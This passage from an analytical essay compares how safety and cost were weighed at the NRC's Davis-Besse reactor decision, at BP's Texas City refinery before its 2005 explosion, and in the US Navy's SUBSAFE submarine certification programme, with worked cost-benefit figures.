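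Under Britain's ALARP test, an employer must justify refusing a safety measure, whereas in the US the NRC must show that any measure beyond the minimum safety requirement is worth its cost. American reactor owners therefore have a strong interest in whether an upgrade counts as going beyond that minimum, and the rule gives no numerical threshold for deciding this.

After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where several reactors failed together, the NRC proposed requiring plants to be able to estimate radiation doses from several sources at once. It justified the requirement as necessary for adequate protection. According to the NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*, a commenter replied that the agency had not shown the requirement was necessary and so had to provide a cost analysis. The NRC removed the requirement. But upgrades beyond adequate protection do not always need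 a numerical case. An NRC table of past rules lists part of a 2011 rule on emergency planning as an improvement whose cost was justified on purely qualitative grounds.

### The price of a dose

The NRC assigns a dollar value to radiation exposure so that it can compare an upgrade's cost with its benefit. It adds up the doses that everyone near a plant would receive and expresses the total in person-rem. If 1,000 people each receive a tenth of a rem, the total is 100 person-rem. The NRC valued one person-rem at $1,000 from the 1970s and $2,000 from 1995, and later raised the value to about $5,200. The latest figure is a $9 million value of a statistical life multiplied by a 5.8 in 10,000 chance that one person-rem causes a fatal cancer. Using the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation now assigns to each death prevented, the result would be about $8,200.

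An invented upgrade shows how the NRC can use this price. A plant has 30 years left to run, and its owner could fit a filter costing $15 million to the reactor building. If the fuel melted, the filter would spare the surrounding population 2 million person-rem. The expected benefit is:

Benefit = accidents per year × years left × dose avoided × price per person-rem

| Chance of an accident per year | Benefit at $2,000 per person-rem | Benefit at $5,200 per person-rem |
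|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1.2m | $3.1m |
| 1 in 25,000 | $4.8m | $12.5m |
| 1 in 15,150 | $7.9m | $20.6m |
| 1 in 5,000 | $24.0m | $62.4m |

The two middle rows use the lower and upper estimates of Davis-Besse's normal chance of core damage from GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). At the current price, the filter is too expensive under the lower estimate but worth buying under the upper one, so two competent analysts could reach opposite conclusions about the same plant. At the older price, it is too expensive under both. A full analysis would discount the later years, which lowers the benefit, and add damage to land and property, which raises it.

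### Cracked nozzles

FirstEnergy's Davis-Besse reactor stands on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. High-pressure water cools the fuel and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The reactor vessel's steel lid weighs 80 tons and is six inches thick. The machinery that moves the control rods passes through the lid in vertical tubes called nozzles.

The NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. Leaking water usually turns to steam at once and leaves harmless dry crystals. If the acid stays wet, it can dissolve carbon steel at up to four inches a year, according to a 1987 industry study. Engineers had also known for years that the alloy in the nozzles tended to crack. France responded by requiring extensive inspections whenever a reactor shut down to refuel, and its plant operators found it cheaper to replace the lids. The NRC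 judged that the cracks grew too slowly to be urgent.

FirstEnergy could not inspect the reactor's lid properly because a structure above it left only 18 small openings, which workers called mouse-holes. GAO reports that the company had put off modifying the structure for over a decade, mainly because of the cost. During refuelling, workers left some of the acid deposits on the lid because the company's restart schedule limited their cleaning time.

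The NRC was also hoping to become more efficient when, in 1999, it closed the office that studied operating experience across the industry. The next year it dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programmes, which inspectors had rarely used because other work took priority. Its inspectors at Davis-Besse saw acid deposits on the reactor lid and air filters clogged with them, but didn't recognise what they meant. The agency rated FirstEnergy a good performer throughout.

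In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around the circumference of several nozzles. Pressure inside the reactor could force a nozzle with such a crack out of the lid, leaving a hole two to four inches wide through which the cooling water would escape. The NRC and the industry identified 12 reactors that already had cracked nozzles or were very likely to develop them. Davis-Besse was one of those considered very likely to develop them.

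### The request for more time

In August 2001 the NRC sent the owners a bulletin asking them to inspect the nozzles by 31 December, which meant shutting the reactors down, or to explain why it would be safe to wait. The owners of all but two of the 12 reactors planned to meet the date. The owner of D.C. Cook unit 2 in Michigan proposed mid-January instead, and the NRC agreed because the reactor had already been shut for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, when the other reactor, Davis-Besse, was due to stop for refuelling anyway. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reports that the company told the NRC that stopping earlier could be expensive and could cause power shortages in Ohio.

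The evidence against waiting was strong but indirect. The same manufacturer had built six other reactors, and all six had cracked, leaking nozzles. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had them too. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through that part of the reactor, so a proven leak would have justified a shutdown without considering cost. But NRC staff believed they needed direct proof to act on the licence, and nobody could get it without shutting down the reactor.

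The NRC staff turned instead to the argument that the plant might be dangerous even if it complied with its licence. The agency had no written guidance for that decision, so the staff used five principles meant for judging licence changes. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only the principle on existing inspection rules and failed the other four, which covered backup defences, safety margins, added risk and monitoring.

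On 21 November the staff sent the commissioners a draft order to shut Davis-Besse down. In the 28 years to 2004, the NRC ordered a running plant to close only once, after it found operators asleep in the control room at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy about the draft and asked whether the company could do anything to avoid the order.

FirstEnergy replied the next day that it would shut the reactor by 16 February, lower the operating temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle blew out. The NRC accepted within days. One official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. NRC staff valued the assigned operator, but later learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the job to someone with other duties.

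### The risk estimate

The NRC's PRA of the delay (the agency calls the method probabilistic risk assessment) had three steps. Analysts put the chance that a nozzle would crack and cause a serious leak at 1 in 50 per year. They took from FirstEnergy an estimate that such a leak would damage the core 1 time in 370. Multiplying the two gave an added risk of about 1 in 18,500 per year. For seven weeks, the NRC then gave a figure of about 1 in 200,000. (Multiplying the annual figure by seven fifty-seconds actually gives about 1 in 138,000, a difference too small to affect the argument.)

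On that estimate, the expected harm from waiting was worth less than one day of the reactor's output. A person-rem was valued at $2,000 in 2001, so an accident exposing people to 2 million person-rem would have counted as $4 billion of harm. A 1 in 200,000 chance of that accident gives an expected harm of $20,000. Davis-Besse could generate 882 megawatts, so at an assumed $30 per megawatt-hour, each day of lost output would cost about $635,000. Any comparison of this kind would have favored waiting, so it mattered whether the reactor had fallen below the floor, where the NRC may not make that comparison.

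GAO hired three academics, from the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, to examine the estimate. They found that it was too low, mainly because the NRC's analysts had considered only nozzles breaking off and ignored the possibility that leaking acid would corrode the lid around them. An internal NRC memo had accepted in 1994 that a cracked nozzle could lead to corrosion of the lid, but concluded that the damage would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength.

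The academics also criticised the NRC for giving a single figure with no range. They thought the range would have been so wide that the estimate's value was questionable. NRC officials disagreed about how much the estimate had mattered. One told GAO he had relied on it, and another said he had ignored it. A third had wanted the reactor shut by December because the data on cracking were too poor to support any such calculation.

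### What FirstEnergy found

Davis-Besse shut down in mid-February 2002. Workers removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor lid and found three cracked nozzles. Next to one was a cavity the size of a pineapple, which FirstEnergy reported to the regulator between 6 and 10 March, according to a letter from NRC (2002). The acid had eaten through the carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the water. The lining had begun to bulge and crack because it was not designed to withstand the pressure.

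If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor. GAO says the core would probably have melted if the emergency systems had then failed. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle leak that caused the damage had released about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the unidentified leakage that the NRC allowed. The plant stayed shut for two years.

### The Inspector General and the auditors

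The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, reported in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay "in large part" because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the expense of an early shutdown. The decision was consistent with an official NRC goal, reducing unnecessary burdens on the industry, but contrary to the purpose of the bulletin. Bell also found that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The head of the reactor office told Bell that he had never intended to issue the order, because he thought he lacked a legal basis for it.

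Nine days later, the NRC's chairman wrote that the commissioners considered four of the five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (Meserve, 2003). He said the agency considers the burden on owners only once it is satisfied that the public is safe, and that its experts had unanimously agreed that the nozzles posed no significant concern before February. The bulletin had always allowed owners to argue for a later date. He also disputed the account of the order, saying that no senior colleague remembered the head of the reactor office expressing such doubts and that the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had failed to justify waiting. He conceded that staff should have written down their reasons sooner and understood FirstEnergy's measures better.

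His best argument was that the experts had been right about the cracks. The inspection found the kinds and sizes of crack they had predicted, and no nozzle was close to breaking off. He said that judging a decision about cracks by corrosion nobody knew about was "Monday-morning quarterbacking". An earlier shutdown would also have changed little, since the cavity was already there by 31 December. But the staff could rule out one way for the lid to fail without knowing whether the lid was sound, and the inspection was valuable partly because it could reveal something they had not predicted.

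GAO could neither confirm nor refute the claim about money, because the NRC kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision and took a year to explain its reasons in writing. GAO didn't necessarily disagree with the decision, given what the staff knew, but said the process lacked credibility. The missing records hurt the NRC most, because if its experts had settled the safety question before anyone considered cost, minutes from November 2001 would have been the best evidence of it.

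GAO and the NRC also disagreed about whether the risk had been acceptable on the NRC's own figures. Under its guidance, the NRC would not normally approve a change that raised the chance of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000 per year. GAO compared this limit with the annual figure of 1 in 18,500 and found that the risk was more than five times the limit. The NRC (2004) replied that the annual figure was an intermediate step, because nobody had proposed running the plant for a year. Spread over the whole of 2002, seven weeks of extra risk came to about 1 in 200,000, which was within the limit.

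The NRC was right that a short exposure to a danger does less harm than a long one, but averaging over a year makes any short delay easy to approve. At the NRC's estimated rate, a plant could run for almost ten weeks before reaching the limit. FirstEnergy's first request, for three months, would have exceeded the limit, while the compromise did not. If the company had asked in February for another seven weeks, that request would also have passed on its own, even though the two delays together would have exceeded the limit. An agency that uses this method has to add up successive delays, or an owner can get a long delay by requesting several short ones.

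### Deciding that a plant is below the floor

The court's ruling bars the NRC from trading adequate protection for money. No one openly proposed such a trade at Davis-Besse. The dispute was over whether the plant still provided adequate protection, and cost could influence that judgment without being mentioned. Shutting down the reactor was certain to cost money immediately, and FirstEnergy could describe that cost in detail, while the NRC's case rested on cracks at other plants. An official would have had to explain the wasted money after shutting down a sound reactor, but would probably never have had to explain a decision to wait.

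The burden of proof also shifted from plant owners to NRC staff during the autumn. The August bulletin required owners to justify running past December, but by November, according to the Inspector General, the staff were having to explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. Nobody could have won that argument, because the date had no scientific basis. The staff had chosen it to give plants five months to prepare, and the NRC estimated that one more day added a risk of about 1 in 7 million. Any deadline, even a sensible one, is open to the objection that one more day adds little risk.

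Part of the problem was that the NRC depended on FirstEnergy, its opponent in the dispute, for information. The NRC reminded GAO that the law requires plant owners to give it complete and accurate information. Its staff had understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the lid at earlier shutdowns, and the six similar reactors had only dry crystals and no corrosion. The agency's review later found that FirstEnergy's answers to the bulletin were inconsistent with other information, and that accurate answers might have exposed the damage a few months earlier. This is a fair complaint against the company, but it is also a reason for a regulator not to postpone an inspection because of assurances that the inspection would test.

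GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, setting out the factors to consider, the weight of each and the standard of evidence. The NRC refused, saying that its existing rules covered the vast majority of cases and that its most senior managers should use their judgement in the rest. Some judgement was unavoidable, because no guidance could have listed every kind of damage in advance. But the NRC could have decided in August what an owner had to produce to be granted a delay, such as recent photographs of a clean lid with every nozzle visible. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all its nozzles and could not have met that condition, so the reactor would have closed in December without anyone having to prove that it was dangerous.

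### The rules in 2026

As of 17 July 2026, the backfit rule still had the structure that the court approved in 1989. The eCFR lists its last amendment as July 2024, before President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 in May 2025. The order required the NRC to finish a wholesale rewrite of its regulations within 18 months, by November 2026. During a lapse in federal funding, a notice on the NRC's Davis-Besse web page, *0350 Oversight Panel for 2002*, listed work under the order among the few tasks that would continue, along with those critical to health and safety.

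Two of the order's instructions could affect backfits. One is to set strict limits on when the NRC may demand design changes after a reactor's construction has started. The other is to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. The price of a person-rem depends on that assumption. If the NRC decided that half the dose avoided in the filter example was harmless, the benefit in the third row of the table would fall from $20.6 million to $10.3 million, and the NRC could no longer justify the filter on those figures.

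An executive order cannot bring cost into the definition of adequate protection, because the 1987 ruling is based on an act of Congress. But the NRC decides what level of protection is adequate, and it could accept a higher risk on scientific grounds without citing cost. Some upgrades that owners must now make regardless of cost would then have to pass the cost test.

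## Budget cuts at BP's Texas City refinery

The owners of an oil refinery in Texas City, near Houston, put off safety work largely because of the cost, as FirstEnergy did at Davis-Besse. Over about 14 years, first Amoco and then BP declined to replace a blowdown drum, a piece of emergency equipment dating from the 1950s. BP, a publicly traded company based in London, took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999.

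BP's goal was "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment", according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). Yet in 1999 BP's headquarters told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by a quarter. Texas City made a profit of over $1 billion in 2004, more than any other BP refinery, so BP was not short of money in the way NASA was. On 23 March 2005 the drum overflowed, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180.

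### The drum that nobody replaced

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives the fullest account of the accident. Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without letting any out, partly because their instruments were faulty. Shortly before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control-room display showed about eight feet.

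Relief valves then opened and sent liquid into the blowdown drum, whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was a contractor working in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which stood 121 feet from the drum.

A flare system would have collected the liquid in a closed drum and burned off the vapour. Amoco's own 1977 safety standard banned new drums that vented to the air. It also required refineries to convert old ones when they outgrew them or made major modifications. The owners nevertheless kept this type of drum on at least six occasions.

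| Date | Occasion | Sum at stake | Why the drum stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Amoco's planners proposed eliminating open stacks | Not stated | Regulators seemed unlikely to require it |
| 1992–94 | The federal workplace regulator, OSHA, cited another unit for unsafe venting and suggested a flare | Not stated | Amoco contested the citation, and OSHA withdrew it in a settlement |
| 1993 | Amoco considered replacing all the stacks with flares while rebuilding the sewers | $400m | Too expensive |
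| 1997 | Amoco replaced the drum and stack | Not stated | It fitted another open stack, which managers later called a "replacement in kind" |
| January 2002 | Engineers offered to size a new flare line so that this unit could use it too | $150,000 saved by fitting a smaller pipe | Financial pressure and uncertainty about future rules |
| 2002–03 | BP's "Clean Streams" project considered a flare while cutting pollution | Project cost rose from $6m to $89m | BP did only what it needed to meet a limit on benzene waste |

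The U.S. Chemical Safety Board gives no estimate for replacing this drum alone, and the larger figures covered much other work. The proposals were mostly part of environmental projects, so they depended on what environmental rules required. The rules exempted emergency releases, which were the most dangerous kind. During the Clean Streams project, engineers also ruled out a flare because nobody had studied how much the unit's relief valves might discharge. Amoco should have finished that study by 1993, and BP's budget cuts had delayed it again, to the end of 2004.

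A flare system at Texas City would have needed enough capacity for the liquid overflowing from the tower. In 1994, operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales also overfilled a tower. That refinery had a flare system, but a pipe from its collecting drum failed and released the fuel. BP needed the missing study to avoid installing a system that was too small.

The drum's record could have supported a rough estimate of the risk. Between 1994 and 2004 the drum had eight serious incidents, six of which produced a flammable cloud at or near the ground. The 2005 explosion caused losses of over $1.5 billion. If one such cloud in a hundred led to a disaster on that scale, the expected loss was about $8 million a year, without placing any value on lives. BP saved $150,000 on the pipe, about one week of that expected loss. The one-in-a-hundred chance is only an assumption, and BP could not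 have made even this estimate reliably because it had no central record of the incidents.

### A quarter off fixed costs

EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that in 1999 John Browne, BP's chief executive, ordered each business unit to cut its cash costs by at least 25% from their 1998 level by 2001. The head of refining told his managers to treat this as a directive. The leader of one refinery refused to make the full cut, thinking it unsafe after years of earlier cuts. Texas City's managers cut fixed costs by 23% in a single year.

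A refinery's fixed costs, such as pay, training and routine maintenance, don't change with how much it produces. Cuts to fixed costs therefore fall heavily on the work that keeps equipment safe. Contracts or the law protect some of these costs, and if they protect half, a 25% cut takes half of the rest. Texas City stopped all training that OSHA did not require, supposedly for the short term, and cut fire drills, inspection staff and maintenance. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45% between 1998 and 1999.

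A uniform percentage target also makes no allowance for earlier cuts. BP's 2002 review found that Texas City's fixed costs had fallen by 52% between 1992 and 1999. On these figures, Amoco made more than two-thirds of that reduction before BP arrived. BP gave neglected and well-kept refineries the same target, although the neglected ones had less left to cut safely.

Staff cuts contributed more directly to the accident. In 1999 Texas City merged two control-room jobs into one, and by 2005 a single operator was running three units. Five months before the explosion, a supervisor warned that the job needed two people, especially when something went wrong. The operator on duty that day had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The training department, which also served neighbouring BP plants, had shrunk from 28 people to eight.

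In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut, this time to capital spending in 2005. The refinery's manager objected that the plant was in poor condition and won back less than half of the money.

Headquarters had financial reasons for pressing Texas City to cut spending. The refinery produced about 10% of BP's refining profit but took 18% of the capital BP spent on meeting environmental and safety rules in refining. BP also wanted to limit investment in refining because refining profits were volatile. The board's rules required employees to follow the shareholders' appetite for risk rather than their own. That is reasonable for financial risks, but the people in the trailers faced a danger that shareholders did not.

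Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by 33% in 2003 and 2004, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that much of the increase paid for unplanned shutdowns and broken equipment. In July 2004, Texas City's leaders told BP's head of refining that equipment problems "had been costly". In the same presentation, they set a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25% because similar refineries spent less, even though past neglect had raised Texas City's costs.

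### The warnings from inside

Many people at Texas City saw the danger and said so, unlike the people in Rasmussen's account of drift. A study that BP commissioned in 2002 warned of a possible major accident, citing more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years. It recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance, mostly for tanks, docks and utilities. It also recommended a separate study of what the processing units needed, which BP never carried out. That October the head of refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and BP's leaders in London warned refineries to curb spending.

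BP's auditors complained in 2003 of a "checkbook mentality", meaning that managers spent whatever money they had instead of asking for enough to deal with the risks they had found. In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and caused a $30 million fire. During an earlier shutdown, workers had found that the pipe was thinning, but nobody repaired it before the unit restarted. BP's investigators concluded that the company had created an environment in which people "justify putting off repairs to the future".

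The refinery's manager then hired the Telos Group, consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. In January 2005 they reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Most employees agreed that managers rewarded production and keeping to budget before anything else, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. The manager accepted the findings. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, a safety plan included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

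These warnings reached people who could increase spending, and some of them did. But much of the extra money went to tanks and docks, and BP did not formally assess how its cost cuts would affect safety before making them.

### Watching the wrong number

BP's executives believed Texas City was getting safer because fewer workers were getting hurt. They relied on the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. This rate mostly reflects accidents such as falls and cuts, which are common and usually affect one person at a time. Engineers use the term "process safety" for preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases, which are rare but can kill many people at once.

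A hypothetical refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 injuries a year, or 1.0 per 100 workers. Its managers halve that rate to 0.5 by enforcing the use of gloves and handrails. Meanwhile, corrosion raises the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Expected deaths from explosions rise twentyfold, from 0.015 to 0.3 a year, but in 49 years out of 50 there is no explosion and the managers see only the improved injury rate.

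The injury rate also leaves out deaths. Three workers died at Texas City in 2004, two of them burned by hot water and steam when they opened a pipe. In July, between the first death and the other two, the refinery reported its "best ever" injury rate. BP's bonus scheme there weighted cost measures at 50% and safety at 10%, and its only safety measure in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate. The head of refining raised the refinery's bonus scores despite the deaths. A BP safety executive said the company's leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved.

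Better measures were available. Leaks and other losses of containment at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process safety repairs and other corrective actions completed fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible said it had fallen since BP stopped counting it towards bonuses in 2003. He had also helped write a 2004 article about three accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. The article said that injury figures were a poor guide to process safety and that BP staff at Grangemouth had "unofficially sacrificed" safety to cost reductions.

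OSHA made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. Injury rates are still worth tracking, since falls and burns kill people too. But to know whether it is neglecting its equipment, a company has to count leaks, overdue inspections and failed alarms.

### The two inquiries and BP's reply

The Safety Board asked BP to set up an independent panel, and BP chose James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to lead it. The Baker Panel found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, and it recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for at least five years. According to Reliable Plant, BP said it would carry out the recommendations.

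The panel found that BP had not always provided enough resources for process safety, but it could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld them to save money. It was not asked to find the causes of the explosion or assign blame. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the causes, concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then BP had left the refinery "vulnerable to a catastrophe".

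BP disputed this. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that company spokesman Neil Chapman said BP's own investigation had not identified funding or budget decisions as root causes. Some evidence supports him. Moving the trailers farther away would have cost little, and BP's procedures already required managers to clear unnecessary people from the area before a restart. Managers also knew that several instruments were faulty but let the restart go ahead.

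But BP's 2002 review had found that the refinery's equipment problems were "clearly linked" to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. Tight budgets had also helped keep the old drum in place and left fewer people to notice that the tower was overfilling. Budget decisions, many of them made by Amoco, are a large part of the reason a single overfilled tower could send fuel into the open air, which the mistakes made that day do not explain.

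### After the explosion

OSHA found 301 deliberate and serious violations at Texas City and fined BP $21 million, the largest fine in the agency's history at the time. The fine was about 2% of the refinery's 2004 profit, so the accident itself gave BP a much stronger financial reason to improve than the fine did. BP promised to remove all 17 open blowdown systems that handled flammable material at its American refineries.

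The early results were mixed. Two more equipment failures at Texas City in 2005 caused about $32 million of damage. That December, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled another tower during a restart after a newly installed level gauge failed. In January 2007, the Baker Panel reported that BP had committed substantial money and staff to improvements, but that it was too early to tell whether they would last. It warned BP not to neglect them when refining profits fell from their high levels.

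By 2025, the recipients of the Safety Board's 26 recommendations had satisfactorily completed 25 of them, according to AIHA (2025). Some of these were addressed to OSHA and the American Petroleum Institute, so the total is a better measure of changes in rules and industry practice than of BP's spending.

OSHA's later inspections are better evidence about Texas City. In October 2009 the agency proposed another $87 million in penalties, mostly because it found that BP had not corrected hazards it had agreed to fix after the explosion. BP contested the findings, but in August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million and spend at least $500 million on safety at the refinery.

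## The US Navy's submarine safety programme

BP kept its refinery running with a blowdown drum that engineers had repeatedly proposed replacing. The US Navy, by contrast, forbids a submarine to dive if its safety certification has expired, however much commanders want it at sea. The rule is part of SUBSAFE, which the Navy created after USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy says it has never lost a submarine that held a SUBSAFE certificate.

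### The loss of *Thresher*

*Thresher* was the first of a new class of fast, deep-diving nuclear submarines. It sank on 10 April 1963 during a test dive off the north-eastern coast of the United States, after nine months in a shipyard. Sullivan (2003), then the admiral responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's account in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

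Nobody knows exactly why *Thresher* sank, but the Navy thinks the trouble began in the pipes. The submarine had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. Shipyard workers had tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the tests did not delay the submarine. Of the joints tested, 14% were substandard. If the untested joints were no better, about 400 of those were also substandard when *Thresher* sailed.

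The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could still have surfaced by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes. According to a U.S. Navy history, the crew also had no quick way to shut off the seawater systems remotely, and some emergency equipment was under bolted deck tiles.

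A volunteer team later sued for the inquiry's records and obtained 1,700 pages of testimony. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the team linked the apparent cause to an increase in operating depth. That is compatible with the explanation that joints were weak, since deeper water puts more pressure on them.

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. It set up SUBSAFE less than two months after the accident and issued the certification rules that December.

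### Losses before and after 1963

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. In the 40 years between the loss of *Thresher* and Sullivan's testimony it lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men. *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the evidence indicated that the programme would not have prevented the loss. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2018) reports that, according to Navy officials, the Navy had still never lost a certified submarine.

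It is fair to leave *Scorpion* out of the certified record, but its loss shows that the rule took time to reach the whole fleet. Five years after creating SUBSAFE, the Navy was still sending at least one uncertified submarine to sea.

Luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 in 40,000. But the old rate includes accidents that SUBSAFE does not address. Surface ships rammed and sank the submarines *S-51* in 1925 and *S-4* in 1927, killing 73 men, according to another U.S. Navy history. If half of the 16 losses were the kind SUBSAFE might prevent, the Navy would have had about seven more of them by 2003 at the old rate, and the chance of having none would still have been about 1 in 800.

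It is harder to show that SUBSAFE caused the improvement. The Navy was also replacing older submarines with nuclear ones, and it changed its designs and operating procedures after *Thresher*. No comparable fleet went without the programme, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the other changes.

### How the programme works

SUBSAFE aims to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan said that even completing the mission was outside SUBSAFE's scope. The Navy uses diagrams to mark a boundary around the structures and systems that matter for these aims, and the strict rules apply inside it. This narrow scope helps to make the rules affordable, and a navy that applied them to all its equipment would soon be asking for exceptions.

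The Navy must certify a submarine's design, materials, construction and testing before its first sea trials, and again after a major overhaul. After the trials, officials review the submarine again before allowing unrestricted operations. Crews and shipyards must then inspect critical equipment at set intervals. According to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026), a submarine must keep its certification current to submerge.

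This is a stop rule that takes effect unless somebody acts to prevent it. A submarine with an expired certificate stays at the pier, and nobody has to prove that it is dangerous. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the regulator's staff had to draft an order to shut down the reactor and then defend it with incomplete evidence.

The certificate depends on "objective quality evidence", the Navy's term for records such as weld forms and test results, signed by the people who did the work and kept for the submarine's life. Without them the Navy cannot certify a part, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. Workers who later open a certified system for repairs must record what they did and show that they restored it properly. British Rail lacked a check of this kind when its technicians left the old wire in place near Clapham.

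Three separate offices share control:

- The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and must also comply with the safety rules.
- The technical authority consists of engineers whom the Navy has formally put in charge of particular subjects. They set the standards and decide whether to allow an exception.
- The safety office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does work for it.

The programme manager presents the evidence for certification with representatives of the other two offices in the room. Any of the three offices can halt the process until a problem is resolved. All three belong to the Navy, so they are less independent than an outside regulator, but a manager who is behind schedule still cannot grant himself an exception.

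Auditors examine a sample of the work on each submarine after construction or a major overhaul. They also audit the shipyards, contractors and headquarters offices, and watch work in progress. Staff attend annual training, where they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many designers and senior managers go on the sea trials, so they share the risk if the work is bad.

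### Complacency in the 1980s

These arrangements needed upkeep. In 1984 the Navy ordered a review of SUBSAFE, and in 1985 it set up the independent safety office. Audits found discrepancies, and SUBSAFE components were involved in several incidents and breakdowns. A group of senior experts then examined the programme, and NASA's loss of *Challenger* made their work more urgent. They found that past success had made people complacent and that staff were beginning to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements.

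The Navy had drifted in the way Rasmussen described, only two decades after losing 129 people. Unlike NASA, it looked for the problem and corrected it before another submarine sank. The Navy also went more than 20 years without losing a certified submarine before it had an independent safety office, so that office cannot fully explain the record.

### USS *Boise*

The best evidence that the Navy keeps to its rule is USS *Boise*, which sat idle for ten years. It was an attack submarine, a type that hunts ships and other submarines, and it needed a long overhaul. The Navy's own shipyards were full. They ranked attack submarines third in priority, behind aircraft carriers and submarines carrying nuclear missiles, according to The Maritime Executive's *USN Gives Up on Long-Delayed Overhaul of Sub USS Boise* (2026).

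| Date | What happened to *Boise* |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Original date for entering a shipyard |
| June 2016 | Normal operations end |
| 2017 | Dive certification lapses |
| 2021 | Limited work begins in a private dry dock |
| 2024 | $1.2 billion overhaul begins |
| 10 April 2026 | Navy announces that it will retire the submarine |

Talcott (2026) gives the 2017 date in *Navy takes nuclear-powered sub offline after $800 million cost run-up*. By the time the Navy gave up, it had spent almost $800 million on *Boise* and finished 22% of the overhaul. Finishing would have cost another $1.9 billion, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Navy ends USS Boise submarine overhaul after price tag soars*, although The Maritime Executive puts the whole budget at $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion. *Boise* would not have returned to sea before 2029. John Phelan, the Navy secretary, said the overhaul would cost 65%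 as much as a new submarine and add only 20% to *Boise*'s life. "We screwed up," he told Talcott. Janes reported that in February the Defense Department's inspector general had already opened an audit of the Navy's management of the contract.

GAO estimates that a submarine of *Boise*'s class costs an average of $219,700 a day to crew and support. At that rate, the Navy spent about $600 million on *Boise* in the roughly seven and a half years between June 2016 and the start of the overhaul. A working submarine would have cost a similar amount over that period, but the Navy could have used it.

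*Boise* was an extreme case of a common problem. By late 2018 two other attack submarines, *San Juan* and *Charlotte*, had lost their certification to dive, according to Defense Daily. GAO found that between 2016 and 2025 attack submarines that were due to return to service spent a total of 8,906 days at the pier, unable to operate normally or enter a shipyard. That is an average of more than two submarines at any time. The Navy's shipyards finished about 11% of attack submarine overhauls on time. The Navy cut the idle time at the pier from 1,518 days in 2022 to 166 in 2025.

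Submarines awaiting retirement now account for more of the waiting time. USS *Pasadena*, whose dive certification has expired, is due to sit at the pier with a full crew from January 2025 until November 2028, at a cost of over $300 million. If nothing changes, GAO expects 15 more submarines to join the queue by 2030, at a cost of $3.1 billion.

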